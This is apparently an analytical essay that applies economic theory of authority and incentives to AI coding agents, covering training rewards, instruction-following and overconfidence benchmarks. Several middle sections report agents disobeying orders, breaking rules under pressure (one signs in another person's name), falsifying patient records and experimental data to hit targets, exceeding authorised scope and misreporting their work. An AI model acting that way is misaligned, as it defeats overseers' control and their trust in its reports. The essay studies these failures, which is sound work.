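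The project is worth less to the overseer once it cannot control the repair. The agent can lose as well, even though it gets to do what it thinks best, because the two sides share the gains from working together.

This version of the example ignores effort, and the parties agree on a fixed fee that splits the expected gains equally. Each side values the project by its own beliefs. If γ is 0.09, the agent obeys at a share of zero because the penalty of 0.06 exceeds the 0.054 needed. The overseer expects 0.9 from the patch. The agent thinks the patch has a 20% chance of success, so it expects 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.018 in satisfaction. The expected gains total 0.918, or 0.459 for each side.

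If γ rises to 0.11, the penalty needed for obedience is 0.066, so the agent disobeys whatever its share, assuming the share can't be negative. Since the agent will rewrite the module anyway, the best remaining arrangement is to let it keep all of any success and pay the overseer a fee. The agent values a success at 1.11 and gives the rewrite an 80% chance, so the project is worth 0.888 in total, or 0.444 each. Both expect less than before, even though the only change is that the agent cares more about success.

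In this example, the loss occurs only over a limited range of γ. The total rises again as γ grows, and at γ = 0.15 it returns to 0.92, its value just before authority broke down. The loss also depends on the overseer being more confident than the agent. If the overseer were only 70% sure of the patch, selling the project to the agent would have been better from the start, and the overseer would never have held authority.

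#### A theory of the firm

*Interpersonal Authority in a Theory of the Firm* (Van den Steen, 2010) later used the link between weak incentives and authority to explain why firms take the form they do. When people openly disagree, a firm has authority over its employees because it owns the assets and gives them low-powered incentives. In the obedience condition, weak incentives reduce what an employee thinks he loses by following a bad order. Central ownership plausibly raises the penalty for disobeying, since a dismissed employee can't take the machines or the customer contracts with him and finish the project his own way.

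A plumber who owns her tools and charges by the job has little to fear from a customer who dislikes her choice of pipe. If a building company pays her a salary and supplies the van, it can tell her which pipe to use. The theory explains why bringing a project inside a firm gives the manager control over it, which earlier theories often assumed. It is also relevant to an old division in economics. Frank Knight described the firm as a place where confident people direct others and carry the risk, while Ronald Coase described it as a place where instructions replace market bargaining. When people disagree openly, the person who carries the risk has a reason to want the others to follow instructions.

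### What the result depends on

The most important premise is that the agent still thinks the order is probably wrong after hearing it. The coding agent starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the rewrite. Suppose it believes the overseer is four times as likely to order a patch when a patch is the right repair as when the rewrite is. The order then brings its odds to even, and the size of its share has no effect on whether it obeys. If it gives the order any more weight, a larger share makes it more obedient. The effect of stronger incentives therefore depends on how much the agent trusts the overseer's judgement relative to its own.

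Managers can also try to change the agent's mind. Van den Steen (2008), in *Authority versus Persuasion*, notes that contracts and norms are rigid in the short run, so a manager who wants to stop an employee from making a mistake must either persuade him or rely on authority. Under the obedience condition, lowering the agent's confidence in the rewrite from 80% to 60% cuts the penalty needed from 0.06 to 0.02 at a share of 0.1, and from 0.6 to 0.2 at a full share. The same change in confidence therefore reduces the penalty by ten times as much when the overseer has to give a full share to motivate effort.

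The overseer must also know how confident the agent is. Suppose the penalty is 0.06 and the overseer thinks the agent's ν is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.9. An agent with ν = 0.6 obeys up to a share of 0.3, while one with ν = 0.9 obeys only up to 0.075. At a share of 0.2, the overseer thinks the agent is as likely to disobey as to obey, and it will find out which agent it has only when the module has been repaired.

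Assuming just two actions, exactly one of which works, exaggerates the conflict. In general, the conflict depends on how much more likely the agent thinks its preferred action is to succeed than the ordered one. Suppose the agent thinks either a rewrite or a patch might work, and gives the rewrite an 80% chance and the patch 70%. The gap is 0.1, so the penalty needed at a full share is also 0.1, one sixth of what it was before. Stronger rewards for success still make obedience harder to secure, but the difficulty may be small enough to ignore.

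The abrupt loss of obedience also depends on the choice being all or nothing. Suppose the agent can rewrite any fraction x of the module, with a penalty of 0.2x. It thinks a complete rewrite is best, but the overseer orders none. If the agent thinks rewriting only a fraction x lowers the project's value by (1 − x)², then with a share α of that value it chooses x = 1 − 0.1/α, or zero if that is negative. It obeys fully at a share of 0.1, rewrites half the module at 0.2, and rewrites nine tenths at a full share. Stronger incentives still weaken obedience, but gradually, and the overseer can settle for partial compliance.

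A more serious difficulty is that the simple model treats the penalty as fixed. Workers who disobey may lose their jobs, and how much they lose depends on how good the job is. Suppose the overseer catches a disobedient agent with probability d before paying the bonus, and then withholds it. Without intrinsic motivation, obedience is worth α(1 − ν) and disobedience (1 − d)αν. The share α cancels out of the comparison, so the coding agent obeys if the chance of getting caught is at least 75%, whether its share is 0.1 or 1. If a dismissed agent also loses future bonuses, a larger share can even strengthen obedience. Van den Steen's result therefore concerns incentives that grow relative to the penalty, since increasing both in proportion doesn't change the agent's choice.

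Finally, the claim that strong motivation leaves people worse off measures each party's welfare by its own beliefs. In the example of intrinsic motivation, the total of 0.918 includes the overseer's 90% confidence in the patch, and the total of 0.888 rests on the agent's 80% confidence in the rewrite. At most one of them can be right. If rewrites in fact succeed 80% of the time, the agent's disobedience raises the chance of working software from 20% to 80%, and a penalty large enough to prevent it does harm. (Part of the gain from giving a confident agent a large share is also a kind of bet between people who disagree, in which both expect to profit.)

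The obedience condition only predicts the agent's choice, so it does not have this weakness. But an overseer that cannot assume its judgment is better than the agent's should be wary of treating every drop in obedience as harmful.

### Pay and authority among human workers

If Van den Steen is right, people who take orders at work should have less of their pay tied to results than people who decide for themselves. *The Economics of Wild Goose Chases* (Prendergast, 2012) lists seven studies of this relationship, all of which find that performance pay is less common where supervisors have authority over what workers do. The studies cover American bank branch managers, division managers and sales staff, manufacturing workers in Italy, managers in Denmark, and national samples from the United States and Britain.

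The pattern holds across countries and occupations, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one industry. However, the table gives only the direction of each relationship. Because firms choose pay and authority together, a correlation between them does not show that raising someone's bonus would make that person disobey. Prendergast gives three other explanations for the correlation.

One explanation for why firms give some workers both freedom and strong incentives is that these workers know more than their bosses. The firm gains by letting them decide, and pays them by results so that they use their knowledge well. Another is that workers need a reason to find things out, which both discretion and a bonus can give them. Neither explanation requires workers and bosses to have different priors.

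Prendergast's own explanation assumes that bosses know more than their workers. A boss can assign a worker to a task with measurable output, and pay the worker a share of it, or to a task whose benefits aren't measured, and pay no bonus. If the worker's share is 20%, a measurable task worth 100 brings the boss 80, so the boss prefers an unmeasured task worth 85. Workers foresee this and have less reason to make an effort. In his simplest case, there is one task of each kind, with returns drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Effort is worth having if it costs less than 2/3, but no bonus can induce it if it costs more than 1/12. As the boss gets more tasks to choose from, bonuses eventually stop working.

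Authority and performance pay also fit badly together in Van den Steen's model, but for a different reason. Prendergast's workers follow orders and withhold effort because they distrust the boss's motives, whereas Van den Steen's agents may trust those motives completely and still refuse an order because they think the boss is mistaken. The two workplaces would look the same in a table that records only who has authority and who has bonuses.

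Differences in how easily performance can be measured could also explain why some salespeople work on commission with little supervision and others on salary under close direction. *The Salesperson as Outside Agent or Employee* examines 13 makers of electronic components and their 159 sales districts in the United States. It found that the harder a salesperson's performance was to evaluate, the more likely a manufacturer was to employ its own sales force, relying on surveillance instead of commission. On this account, a firm supervises people because it can't tell from the results whether they did well. Van den Steen's effect should appear even when success is easy to measure, so comparing jobs with equally measurable results would help separate the two explanations.

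Research on the attitudes of sales staff tests a different part of the theory. Oliver and Anderson (1994), in *An Empirical Test of the Consequences of Behavior- and Outcome-Based Sales Control Systems*, asked sales representatives how their firms managed them. Under behavior-based control, managers direct and monitor how people sell, while under outcome-based control they give little direction and reward results. Khusainova (2023), in *The effect of sales force control systems on cognitive and affective motivation*, summarises the study's main finding on motivation. Among 347 respondents, behavior-based control went with more intrinsic motivation, and outcome-based control went with more extrinsic motivation, the desire for rewards such as pay.

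This finding doesn't refute the prediction that intrinsically motivated people are less likely to work under authority, although it appears to contradict it and gives it no support. Surveys of this kind usually define intrinsic motivation as enjoyment of an activity for its own sake, whereas in Van den Steen's model it means caring whether the project succeeds. A salesperson who loves meeting customers but has no strong opinion about the sales strategy has little reason to disobey. The way a firm manages people may also change what motivates them, which would produce the same correlation even if no firm avoided motivated recruits.

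The data are also limited in scope. *An Empirical Investigation of Perceptual Incongruence Between Sales Managers and Salespeople* (Lapierre and Sinclair-Desgagné, 2004) reports that Oliver and Anderson relied on salespeople in the electronic components industry and themselves called for surveys of managers and of other industries. (Khusainova's summary, however, describes data from both managers and salespeople.) When Lapierre and Sinclair-Desgagné surveyed both groups in three Canadian high-tech industries, managers and salespeople described the control system differently, so how much authority a salesperson appears to be under depends partly on which group is surveyed.

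Khusainova's survey of 196 salespeople also suggests that authority and incentives are not strict alternatives. Salespeople who reported more management control over their results also tended to report more control over their methods, with a correlation of 0.67. The correlation should be negative if firms always chose one or the other. The survey measured perceptions of management rather than pay records, and closely managed salespeople may report more of both kinds of control, so it is weaker evidence than the seven studies in Prendergast's table. Still, many firms evidently set targets and give detailed instructions at the same time. This is consistent with the obedience condition if their employees mostly agree with the instructions, or if the penalty for ignoring them is large.

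A direct test would measure beliefs and disobedience as well as pay. An experimenter could ask workers which of two methods they expect to succeed, order some to use the other, set a fixed fine for disobeying, and randomly assign bonuses for success. Van den Steen's condition predicts that larger bonuses will produce more disobedience among workers who still think the order is wrong. If the experimenter instead pays workers a little extra for using a method they expect to fail, larger bonuses should produce less disobedience. Better information, distrust of the boss and poor measurement can each explain why authority and bonuses rarely go together, but none predicts this reversal.

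## Whether the result holds for trained systems

Van den Steen's agent knows the terms of its contract and then decides whether to follow an order. A reinforcement learning agent may never make such a decision based on known terms, because rewards change the agent itself. Whether a larger reward for success makes a trained agent less obedient depends on what "larger" means for a training signal and on whether training reinforces the agent's confidence or its actual success.

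### What makes a training reward strong

Suppose the coding agent earns α when the software works and loses c when it rewrites the module against orders. As in the economic model, multiplying both by ten doesn't change an ideal maximiser's policy, because the same policy still has the highest expected reward. A stronger incentive therefore has to mean a larger outcome reward relative to the disobedience penalty, or larger rewards relative to something that stays fixed.

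In language-model training, that something is often the term that keeps the policy near its starting point. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, set out the usual objective, which is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution over responses has moved from the starting one. The policy that maximises it is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

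where π₀ is the starting policy and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. They call 1/β the reward strength. In their example, a model answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. A user values the neutral response at 2 and the other at 1. With β = 1, rewards equal to those values raise the neutral share to only 23%. Rewards of 3 and 0 raise it to 69%, although the user's preferences are the same. Wang and colleagues also cap the rewards, because a policy that moves too far from its starting point can score highly while producing worse or incoherent text.

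Their paper does not deal with orders or penalties. The derivation that follows is new: it puts the coding agent into their formula, with illustrative numbers. The agent can obey by patching or disobey by rewriting, and exactly one of the two repairs works. Let p be how often the agent is in fact right when it and the overseer disagree. Obeying then earns α(1 − p) on average and disobeying earns αp − c, a difference of α(2p − 1) − c. Dividing the formula for rewriting by the formula for patching removes Z, and taking logarithms gives

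log-odds of disobeying after training = log-odds before training + (α(2p − 1) − c)/β

The odds of disobeying are the probability of disobeying divided by the probability of obeying. Suppose they start at 1 to 9, meaning the agent disobeys 10% of the time, and c and β are both 0.1. If the agent is right in 80% of disputes and α is 0.5, the log-odds rise by 2. This multiplies the odds by about 7.4, so the agent then disobeys 45% of the time. If α is 1, the log-odds rise by 5 and the agent disobeys 94% of the time.

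| Outcome reward α | Disobedience if the agent is right in 40% of disputes | If right in 60% | If right in 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 10% | 45% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 23% | 94% |

A larger reward for success makes the agent less obedient when it is usually right and more obedient when it is usually wrong. As the reward grows, the penalty needed for a given level of obedience rises in the first case and falls in the second. To hold disobedience at 1% when the agent is right in 80% of disputes, the developer needs a penalty of about 0.54 at α = 0.5 and 0.84 at α = 1.

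Scaling α and c together now has an effect, provided β stays fixed. At α = 0.5 and p = 0.8, doubling both raises disobedience from 45% to 86%, exactly as halving β would. At p = 0.4, the same doubling lowers disobedience from 1.5% to 0.2%. Scaling up every reward therefore strengthens whichever behaviour the rewards already favoured. As β approaches zero, the agent approaches the ideal maximiser, which disobeys whenever α(2p − 1) exceeds c. This is the original obedience condition without intrinsic motivation and with p replacing the agent's belief strength, ν.

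The formula describes where training would end if the algorithm found the best policy, but real algorithms only approximate it. Training also can't reinforce a rewrite until the agent tries one, so a starting policy that never disobeys won't learn to, however large the reward for success.

### Being right and feeling sure

Van den Steen's condition uses ν, the agent's confidence in its own choice, while the log-odds formula uses p, how often the agent is actually right. A bigger bonus makes a confident employee resist the patch more, even if such employees are right only 40% of the time. If a developer trains a coding agent with the same 40% record on real results, a larger outcome reward makes it disobey less, because its rewrites fail more often than they succeed.

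The agent's confidence still affects where training starts. If an overconfident agent initially disobeys half the time and is right in 40% of disputes, training with the same c and β reduces its disobedience to 12% at α = 0.5 and to 5% at α = 1. Overconfidence slows the correction, but a larger reward for success speeds it up. The economic theory would suggest the opposite if one assumed that ν enters the training signal directly.

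This reassurance depends on two conditions. First, the reward must depend on whether the software works. If the agent can pass the tests by editing them, p in the formula becomes how often disobeying earns the reward, which may be close to always, instead of how often the agent is right. Second, the disputes in training must resemble the ones the agent meets afterwards.

Suppose an agent is trained on web applications, where it is right in 80% of disputes, and then works on an old payroll system, where it would be right in 40%. If it behaves as it did in training, an agent trained at α = 0.5 chooses the right repair for the payroll system 51% of the time, and one trained at α = 1 does so only 41% of the time. An agent that always obeyed would choose correctly 60% of the time. Adding payroll disputes to training helps if the agent can tell the two kinds of software apart, because it then learns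 to override orders on the web applications but almost never on payroll. If it can't tell them apart and sees equal numbers of each, p is 0.6 throughout, and at α = 1 it disobeys 23% of the time on both.

An agent that plans can act in a new situation without a habit carried over from training. It can look at the payroll system, estimate that a rewrite has an 80% chance of working, and weigh that against the order. The agent has had no payroll results to correct its estimate, so its choice depends on ν, as in the economic model, and the more weight it puts on success, the less willing it is to obey. The belief effect therefore occurs mainly in situations that training did not cover, in systems that base their choices on what they have learned about the world.

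The formula can't determine whether a larger α in training leaves such a system with a greater concern for success. Two agents might both override 94% of orders on web applications. One may have come to value working software far above obedience, while the other has learned only that the people who oversee web applications often choose the wrong repair. On the payroll system, the first would override an order whenever it saw a small advantage in doing so, but the second would have little reason to disobey an overseer it had never worked with. The o3 snapshots trained on invented documents acted on learned beliefs about reward, but their task did not involve an order they thought mistaken.

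### Inattention to instructions

An experimenter could give language models the same test as human workers, with randomly assigned bonuses and a fixed fine for disobeying, but researchers have mostly studied other questions. For example, *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) cites private information and misaligned goals as the reasons to use economic theory. The experiments on instruction following and performance pressure are still informative, because they show how many other things can make a capable system disobey.

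A trained system may lose track of its instructions. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) added one, two or three format rules to mathematics problems ranging from primary school to international competitions. A rule might forbid commas, require lowercase letters or limit the answer to 500 words, and a program checked compliance. Across 420 prompts and 23 reasoning models, the most compliant model, Qwen3-14B, followed all the rules in a prompt only 51% of the time. Fu and colleagues report that training for reasoning, whether by imitating long worked solutions or by reinforcement learning, often improved mathematical accuracy but reduced compliance. Compliance fell further as the reasoning grew longer. Limiting the reasoning's length restored some compliance but reduced accuracy. They suggest that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and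 the answer.

Differing priors cannot explain this result, because the rules, such as a ban on commas, make no claim about how to solve the problem. Inattention fits the findings on length, but so does an effect of reward, since a grader that scores only the final answer doesn't penalize a model for ignoring a format rule. Most of the models also solved fewer problems when the prompt contained rules, and the score of one small model trained by reinforcement learning, DeepScaler-1.5B-Preview, fell from 58% to 36%. If following a rule lowers accuracy, the log-odds formula predicts that training will make a model less and less likely to follow it, even if the model remembers it perfectly.

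The benchmark does not separate the two explanations. It also does not show that reasoning ability determines whether a model follows the rules, since Qwen3-4B followed them more often than a distilled model with 70 billion parameters. All 23 models tested were open models available by spring 2025, so the compliance rates are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

### Pressure to finish the task

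In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) largely ruled out inattention and varied the pressure to succeed. They built seven fictional organisations with staff directories, internal documents, chat and work tools, and wrote 97 scenarios in which an agent could complete its task only by breaking a rule. A typical rule required a second signature before a payment. In one version of each scenario, the rule appeared in an internal document that the task pointed to. In another, the user stated it in the instruction. The user never had authority to waive the rule.

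Each of the 12 open models attempted every task with and without pressure to persist. The pressure consisted of standing instructions to complete tasks, a sentence in the user's message asking the agent not to stop until the work was done, and up to six automatic reminders if it stopped early. On average across the models, pressure raised the violation rate from 32.2% to 43.6% for document rules and from 4.7% to 8.5% for rules stated by the user. Under pressure, gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7% of document rules, while GLM 5.3 broke 1.0%.

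The agents had usually seen the rule. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under pressure, the relevant section had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, read a sample of transcripts and found that in 87 of 98 cases the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. In one run, Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant that lacked the required second signature. It tried to sign in someone else's name, failed, and reported that the payment was waiting. After the second reminder, it noted that an exceptional payment route was meant for re-sending money that a bank had returned, but used it anyway. When the user had stated the signature rule, the same model withheld the payment through all six reminders.

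The reminders seem to have put pressure on the agents rather than made them think the user had given permission. Each reminder included a line saying it did not come from the user, and agents mistook a reminder for the user's consent in only 4 of the 91 sampled violations that involved a reminder. Messages containing only that line had no significant effect in 23 of 24 combinations of model and rule position. In half the cases where an agent broke a rule only under pressure, it did so before any reminder arrived.

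More pressure to succeed thus led to more disobedience, as the economic model predicts, but the agent and overseer in these scenarios agree about what will succeed. Both can see that keeping the rule leaves the task unfinished, so in the general obedience condition, s, the probability that the ordered action succeeds, is zero for each of them. Putting more weight on completion then makes violations more attractive even when their priors are the same. The earlier case of differing goals had the opposite result because the ordered patch was also the most likely way to succeed. Here the organisation wants the rule kept even if the task goes unfinished, but the agent's measure of success does not account for this.

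In 83% of the sampled violations under pressure, the agent gave the user's goal as its reason, which also suggests that its priorities led to the violations. A mistaken belief could still have contributed. An agent might think that the user has the authority to set a document rule aside, or that the absent signer would have agreed. Lee and colleagues did not ask about such beliefs, but they could ask copies of the agent, with and without the pressure, how likely each one is to be true. If violations rose under pressure while these estimates stayed the same, the pressure would be affecting how much weight the agent gives to completing the task.

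The study also tests a described incentive, because the pressure came from prompts and the models' training did not change. For persistence acquired in training, Lee and colleagues cite OpenAI's technical report on the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to their summary, agents trained to be persistent seldom gave up and turned increasingly to forbidden methods on tasks they could not solve. This is closer to a trained incentive, but an incident has no comparison group of less persistent agents on the same tasks.

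### Performance targets

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* tests how agents handle conflicts between a numerical target and rules in their initial instructions. Each of its 40 scenarios has a mandated version, which orders the agent to ensure the outcome, and an incentivised version, which only describes what a good result would bring. Across the 12 models, the rate of serious violations ranged from 0% of runs (Claude Opus 4.7) to 62.8% (Grok 4.20), as judged by a panel of other models. In 473 completed pairs, a model broke its constraints in both versions 109 times, only in the mandated version 50 times, and only in the incentivised version 30 times. Models therefore broke their constraints in 34% of mandated runs and 29% of incentivised runs. Both versions include a target, so the comparison measures the effect of the wording but not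 of the target.

When the researchers later asked the models to assess their own runs, the models judged 247 of the 298 violations (83%) to be unethical. Ignorance of the rules therefore probably does not explain most of the failures. However, a judgement made afterwards, in a different role, may not match what the model took into account while it was working. The models also judged whether the action was acceptable, while the economic theory depends on whether the agent thought it would work.

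A conflict over a target can easily look like a disagreement about facts. In one scenario, MiniMax-M2.7 had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file met the laboratory cut-off. The other 25 had values just above it. The model decided that those values were probably data entry errors and overwrote them with lower ones. By its own account, it disagreed with its overseer about the accuracy of the records, but nothing in the records suggested an error, and the supposed errors affected exactly the patients whose ineligibility kept it from meeting its target. Showing the same files to copies of the model with no target would help reveal whether the target had produced the belief.

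The setting can matter as much as the target. In two scenarios, the agent checked experimental data against a statistical threshold and wrote a report. Models manipulated the data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when preparing the renewal of a government research grant. Perhaps they expected worse consequences from deceiving a funder, which would act like a larger c. They may equally have learned different habits from text about journals and grants. The benchmark's designers make no claim about which training methods cause or prevent such violations, and no humans checked the judging models' scores.

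### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, internal tests had found that the model could continue a task without asking the user's permission and sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe. It was also less reliable in describing what it had done, but it had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance persistence with staying within the permitted scope.

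The problem looks like a reversal of earlier progress. In its safety overview for the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had reported that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. A natural conclusion is that OpenAI raised the reward for finishing tasks and got less obedience as a result. A larger α with the same c would produce both changes if exceeding the authorised scope usually helped to finish the task.

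Other causes would produce them too. The new model may have become more confident that users would approve of what it did, or lost track of users' limits during longer tasks. OpenAI's graders may have failed to notice some breaches, in which case the penalty was rarely applied in training. The inaccurate reports do not settle the matter, because an agent that expects a penalty for disobedience has a reason to hide it whether it disagrees about facts or about goals. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause of the regression, which the press accounts do not identify. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that a different model got round OpenAI's network restrictions on 20 September, so that incident is not evidence about this one.

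OpenAI has since announced a successor in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and then reported its safety tests in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. Because OpenAI compared them with GPT-6 and not with the shelved GPT-6.1, the finding doesn't show which change in training made 6.1 worse. OpenAI could test whether incentive strength was responsible by repeating the last stage of training from the same starting model, varying only the reward for completion.

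## Whether agents trust their own judgement too much

A planning agent acts on its own confidence in situations its training did not cover. If it disobeys its overseer, whether that helps or harms the overseer depends on how well the agent judges its own work and how much weight it gives the overseer's opinion.

### A benchmark for weighing advice

Suppose the coding agent is 80% sure that a rewrite is the right repair, and then its overseer says "patch". The overseer names the right repair 75% of the time, whichever repair is right, so it is three times as likely to say "patch" when a patch is right as when a rewrite is. The agent's odds on the rewrite should therefore fall from 4 to 1 to 4 to 3, which is a confidence of 57%. If the agent treats the overseer as only 60% reliable, it divides its odds by 1.5 instead of 3, and its confidence falls only to 73%.

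An agent that stays at 73% is overweighting its own judgement, because it has moved less towards the other view than the reliability of both sides warrants. One way to measure this is to divide the agent's actual change in confidence by the change that Bayes' rule requires. The agent's confidence fell by 7 points when it should have fallen by 23, to 57%, which gives a ratio of about 0.3. A ratio of 1 is correct, and a higher ratio means that the agent gives the advice too much weight. Overweighting its own judgement makes the agent much harder to direct. If it has a full share of the reward for success, the penalty needed to make it obey is 0.45 at 73% confidence, compared with 0.14 at 57%.

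Using this benchmark requires knowing how often each party is right. Without a record of the overseer's past orders, an agent that puts the overseer's reliability at 60% may simply have a different prior. The calculation also treats the order as new evidence, which it isn't if the overseer's opinion comes from repair records the agent has already taken into account.

Three faults can make an agent favour the rewrite too strongly, and each needs a different check. The first is overestimating its chance of success. Suppose the agent is poorly calibrated, so that its rewrites work only half the time when it gives them an 80% chance. It should have started at 50% and dropped to 25% after hearing the order. Its final estimate of 57% is therefore too high, even though it weighed the order correctly. The overseer can find this fault by comparing the agent's forecasts with results.

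The agent may also overestimate the precision of its estimates. Suppose it expects the rewrite to take 10 hours, give or take 1, when its estimates are typically out by 4. The overseer expects 16 hours and is also typically out by 4. Bayes' rule weights each estimate by one over the square of its typical error, so the two should count equally, which gives 13 hours. Because the agent assumes its own typical error is 1 hour, it gives its estimate 16 times the weight of the overseer's and settles on about 10.4 hours. The agent's forecasts may be right on average and still have this fault, so the overseer has to compare the size of the agent's errors with the margins it gave.

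Finally, the agent may discount advice because it underrates the overseer, as in the 60% case. The only way to detect this is to test how the agent responds to advice of known reliability. An agent can have one of these faults without the others. For example, it can be far too sure of its work and still give too much weight to anyone who contradicts it.

### Why rational agents can look overconfident

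An agent can follow Bayes' rule exactly and still tend to do worse than it predicts. In *Rational overoptimism (and other biases)*, Van den Steen (2004) traced this to how agents choose actions. Agents with differing priors overestimate some actions' chances of success and underestimate others. An agent that picks the action it thinks most likely to succeed is therefore more likely to pick one it has overestimated.

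Suppose two repairs each work half the time, and an agent's prior estimate for each is equally likely to be 40% or 60%. The agent picks a repair it rates at 60% unless it rates both at 40%, which happens a quarter of the time. Its estimate for the repair it chooses is therefore 55% on average. With five such repairs, the average is 59%. The agent tends to overestimate the repair it chooses, even though its errors across all the repairs average out to zero.

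Van den Steen shows that such agents also credit success to their own choice and blame failure on outside factors. Suppose a sound method works 80% of the time and an unsound one 20%. An agent that was 90% sure its method was sound will still be 69% sure after a failure, and will mostly blame bad luck. An observer who started at 50% will be only 20% sure after the same failure, even though both have updated correctly.

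The argument holds only if priors differ and the agent sees no reason to correct its own. An agent that regarded its prior as a random draw would lower its estimate of whatever it had chosen. Hanson's pre-rationality condition, which requires an agent to consider how it came by its prior, tends to favour the same correction.

Decision analysts call a closely related effect the optimiser's curse. Suppose the coding agent compares ten equally good plans, and its estimate of each contains an independent random error drawn from a bell curve. The agent picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest error. The largest of ten such errors averages about 1.5 standard deviations (a measure of their typical size), so the agent overestimates its chosen plan by that much on average. The figure is about 0.6 for two plans and 2.5 for a hundred, so the overestimate grows as the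 agent compares more plans.

Suppose the overseer orders an eleventh plan, just as good as the others. If the agent's errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, on average it will think its favourite is 15 points more likely to succeed than the ordered plan. At a full share, stopping the agent from disobeying for no benefit would take a penalty of 0.15.

The optimiser's curse arises when an agent has noisy estimates, chooses the plan with the highest one, and doesn't correct for having chosen it. It doesn't require differing priors. A Bayesian agent that knew how noisy its estimates were would pull each one towards the average. It would pull them halfway if the plans' true values varied as much as the errors, and all the way if it knew that the plans were equally good. An agent can therefore avoid this mistake, whereas the agent in Van den Steen's argument sees nothing to correct.

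A similar effect can make agents overestimate the precision of their conclusions. In *Overconfidence by Bayesian-Rational Agents*, Van den Steen (2011) points out that Bayesian agents overweight information whose precision they overestimate and underweight information whose precision they underestimate. Suppose an agent has two tests, each with a precision of 1 (one divided by the square of the standard deviation of its errors). It thinks one has a precision of 1.5 and the other 0.5, so it is right on average. It gives the first test three quarters of the weight and expects the combined estimate to have a precision of 2. Equal weights would have achieved that, but the agent's weights give only 1.6. With ten such tests, it expects a precision of 10 and gets 8. Van den Steen finds that the overestimate tends to grow as agents get more data. The argument assumes that agents misjudge the precision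 of their sources and rely on those misjudgements when combining the sources.

Experience does not always correct such errors. Lemoine (2024), in *Rationally misplaced confidence*, shows that overconfidence and underconfidence can each persist in a Bayesian learner when effort and ability reinforce each other. The learner's opinion of its ability affects how hard it tries, which affects how much it learns from the result. Which error persists depends on how effort changes the spread of results. This argument requires an agent that chooses its effort and keeps learning about itself, so it doesn't fit a language model with fixed parameters and no memory of earlier tasks.

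To check whether an agent's overconfidence arises because the agent chooses which repairs to make, an overseer can ask it for forecasts about repairs that someone else picked at random. If choice explains the overconfidence, those forecasts should be right on average.

### Forecasts of success

Coding agents are much too sure that their work will pass its tests. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines in four files. Other copies of the same model estimated the chance that each attempt would succeed, some partway through the attempt and others from the finished patch. They could read the code but not run the tests.

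| Model | Predicted success, three quarters of the way through | Predicted success, finished patch | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17% | 61% | 27% |

The models were more often overconfident than underconfident. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed tasks gave at least a 70% chance of success, while only 11% of those for successful tasks gave less than a 30% chance. The one exception in the table is Claude Opus 4.5, which was too pessimistic three quarters of the way through a task. Its doubts, like those of the other models, did little to distinguish failures from successes, because confidence fell during the work by about as much on tasks that would succeed as on tasks that would fail.

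The forecasts for finished patches also did little to distinguish those that passed from those that failed. When Kaddour and colleagues compared a passing patch with a failing one, the reviewing copy gave the passing patch the higher estimate 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. An overseer who keeps a record of results can learn that "73%" from GPT-5.2-Codex means about a 35% chance of passing, but will still not know which patches to distrust.

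Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 points. In one case, a copy found a one-line fix for a missing field in library catalogue software plausible and gave it an 85% chance of working. A copy told to look for bugs noticed that a later function would still leave the field out, and gave it 25%. The patch failed. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad patches equally, so it corrected the average without improving the model's judgement of individual patches. It seemed to help the other two models more, but the sample was too small to be sure.

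The selection effects described by Van den Steen can't explain most of this. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts averaged 99% before there was any patch, so it had not yet chosen one to overrate. The models were also overconfident about one another's patches. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than other models', but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's patches 19 points above its own. Difficulty may explain some of the overconfidence, because an agent that expects an ordinary bug will guess too high on unusually hard ones and too low on easy ones. But these copies could inspect the code, and they still gave most failing patches a good chance of passing.

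Overestimating success does not in itself make an agent disobedient, because obedience depends only on the gap between how the agent rates its own action and how it rates the ordered one. Suppose an agent prefers a rewrite to the patch it was ordered to make, and gives them an 80% and a 75% chance of success when the true chances are 35% and 30%. It is far too confident about both, but the gap is still five points, so it has no more reason to disobey than it would with accurate estimates. Kaddour and colleagues asked models about one attempt at a time, so their results don't show whether models exaggerate the gap between their own plans and someone else's.

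### Defending a visible answer and hearing contrary advice

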